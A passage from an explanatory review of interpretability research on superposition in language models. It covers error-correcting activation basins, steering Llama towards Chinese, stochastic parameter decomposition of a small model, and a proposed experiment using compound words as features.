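| Random | no data | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The random differences are the strictest control, because they are built like the contrastive directions but don't correspond to any shared concept. The MELBO interval overlaps with that of the random differences, so the evidence is stronger for the contrastive and autoencoder directions than for the MELBO ones. The contrastive result held in five other models, with averages between 2.24 and 2.63 across all the models and settings tested. p fell steadily to 2 as the researchers rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones.

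They also applied the test to a small noise-removing network whose features they knew. In that network, p was 3 to 3.4 along the true features and 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. The lower values in language models could therefore come from measuring strong error correction along slightly wrong directions, though weaker correction would also produce lower values.

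Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that the model may instead have learned a general robustness to small changes, or may pull unusual activity back towards a curved region where activity from ordinary text lies. In preliminary searches for directions with a high p, they also found some that don't otherwise behave like features, so a high p is not enough to identify a feature. The test also doesn't separate storage from computation, because a model with one neuron per function would still benefit from removing interference between its stored features.

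Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied the same robustness in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They moved a model's activity along a circle through two activations from real text and measured how much the next few layers stretched or compressed each part of the circle. The layers compressed the space around each activation and stretched the space between them, as if each activation lay in its own basin that attracted nearby activity. Pairs of artificial activations with similar statistics generally shared one basin.

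The basins also affect what the model writes. The researchers steered Llama from English to Chinese by adding a vector to its activity. In one version, they adjusted the vector's strength each time so that the activity landed in the Chinese basin. On a new kind of text, this left 6.6% of the tokens in other scripts, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength.

Basins are consistent with either kind of correction. If the model corrects each feature separately, as in the theory, every valid combination of features should have a basin. If it pulls activity towards familiar text, only familiar combinations should have basins. Testing combinations the model has never encountered could help distinguish these explanations. Finlayson and colleagues find that the correction happens mainly in the feedforward layers, which contain the neurons, but neither study identifies the neurons responsible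 or shows that several features share them.

### Splitting the weights into components

Even if several functions share neurons, it might be possible to separate the weights that implement each one. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed writing a network's weights as a sum of simple components, only a few of which the network needs for any given input. One test case was the network that later became the subject of the compressed-computation dispute. The method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, was impractical because it required too much compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more scalable successor, which other researchers applied to one layer of GPT-2 Small.

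In May 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed a whole language model for the first time. The model was small, with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method splits each weight matrix into subcomponents, each of which reads the activity along one direction and writes the result along another. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for functions in superposition.

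A second network predicts which subcomponents matter at each token. The model's output must then stay nearly the same when any combination of the others is removed, including combinations optimised to change the output as much as possible. Without this requirement, the method could create a separate component for every training example and reproduce the outputs without describing how the model works.

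The decomposition used 9,972 of the 38,912 subcomponents, and about 205 of them mattered at each token. Keeping only the important ones raised the model's loss from 2.71 to about 2.95, a level the original model had reached after 11% of its training compute. The optimiser could still find damaging combinations if it searched long enough, so the decomposition only partly met its requirement.

Sharing was clearest in the attention layers, where most of the subcomponents that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to have weights in several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues traced behaviours such as attending to the previous token across these heads, so a single head isn't the natural unit for those behaviours.

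There is less evidence of shared neurons. One subcomponent in the first layer responds to words about women and also to scientific text, but this could be a failure to separate two functions. Comparing counts doesn't show whether neurons are shared either. The model has 12,288 neurons, more than the subcomponents in use across all its matrices, but each subcomponent is only a linear step, and the nonlinear functions arise where subcomponents combine inside the neurons. A test of shared computation would have to examine these interactions, and Bushnaq and colleagues have only preliminary results on them.

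One of their examples shows how easily a circuit can look simpler than it is. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. With only six subcomponents switched on, the probability rises to 0.895, which suggests that they explain the prediction. But when the optimiser partly restores the others in the most damaging way, the probability falls below 0.0005. With a circuit of 150 subcomponents, it is 0.443 under the same kind of test. The six promote "her", but many others are needed to suppress competing predictions.

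Computation in superposition would make it harder to decide how strict such a test should be. Circuits that share neurons pass small amounts of noise to one another even when inactive, as in *Circuits in Superposition 2*. An optimiser can combine enough of this noise to change the output, so requiring complete robustness could rule out a correct decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues don't yet know how much robustness to require.

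The method also assumes that a network's weights are the sum of the weights for its different functions. Olah and colleagues give a case where this is doubtful. If a network stores two features as opposites in one dimension and has to double both, a single weight of 2 is enough, but adding a weight of 2 for each feature would give 4. According to a comment on the forum post *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the method would also have trouble separating many circuits in one layer that are all active on every token.

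For comparison, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that 12% to 31% of the weights in weight-sparse transformers have a single short description. Most of the weights didn't have one, even though these models have so few connections.

### The missing experiment

In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues say the question of which functions a network can compute in superposition has been partly answered. They found no proof that training leads to the known constructions. Such a proof would have to show that the network itself computes the functions, not just that an outside readout can find them. They also suggest varying the task and the loss exponent together to find out which causes networks to share neurons.

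For language models, they call for an independently justified list of features and a count of how many a layer represents. They found no such count for an intermediate layer of any trained network, and no test of whether attribution graphs predict the effects of interventions better than graphs built from random directions with the same reconstruction quality.

Compound words could provide such a list, because researchers can choose thousands of them and know when each occurs. The smallest Pythia model has about 12,000 neurons across all its layers, so 15,000 compounds would outnumber them. Researchers would have to show that a linear readout without a threshold recovers each compound from one layer's neurons but not from that layer's input. They could then replace the neuron activity for one compound with the pattern for another, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did with codewords in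 their toy network. If later layers use these patterns, the model should continue the text as though it contained the other compound, while random patterns of the same size should not have that effect. If the compounds are readable but the swaps change nothing, the readable ANDs are probably a by-product of mixing, like those in an untrained network.
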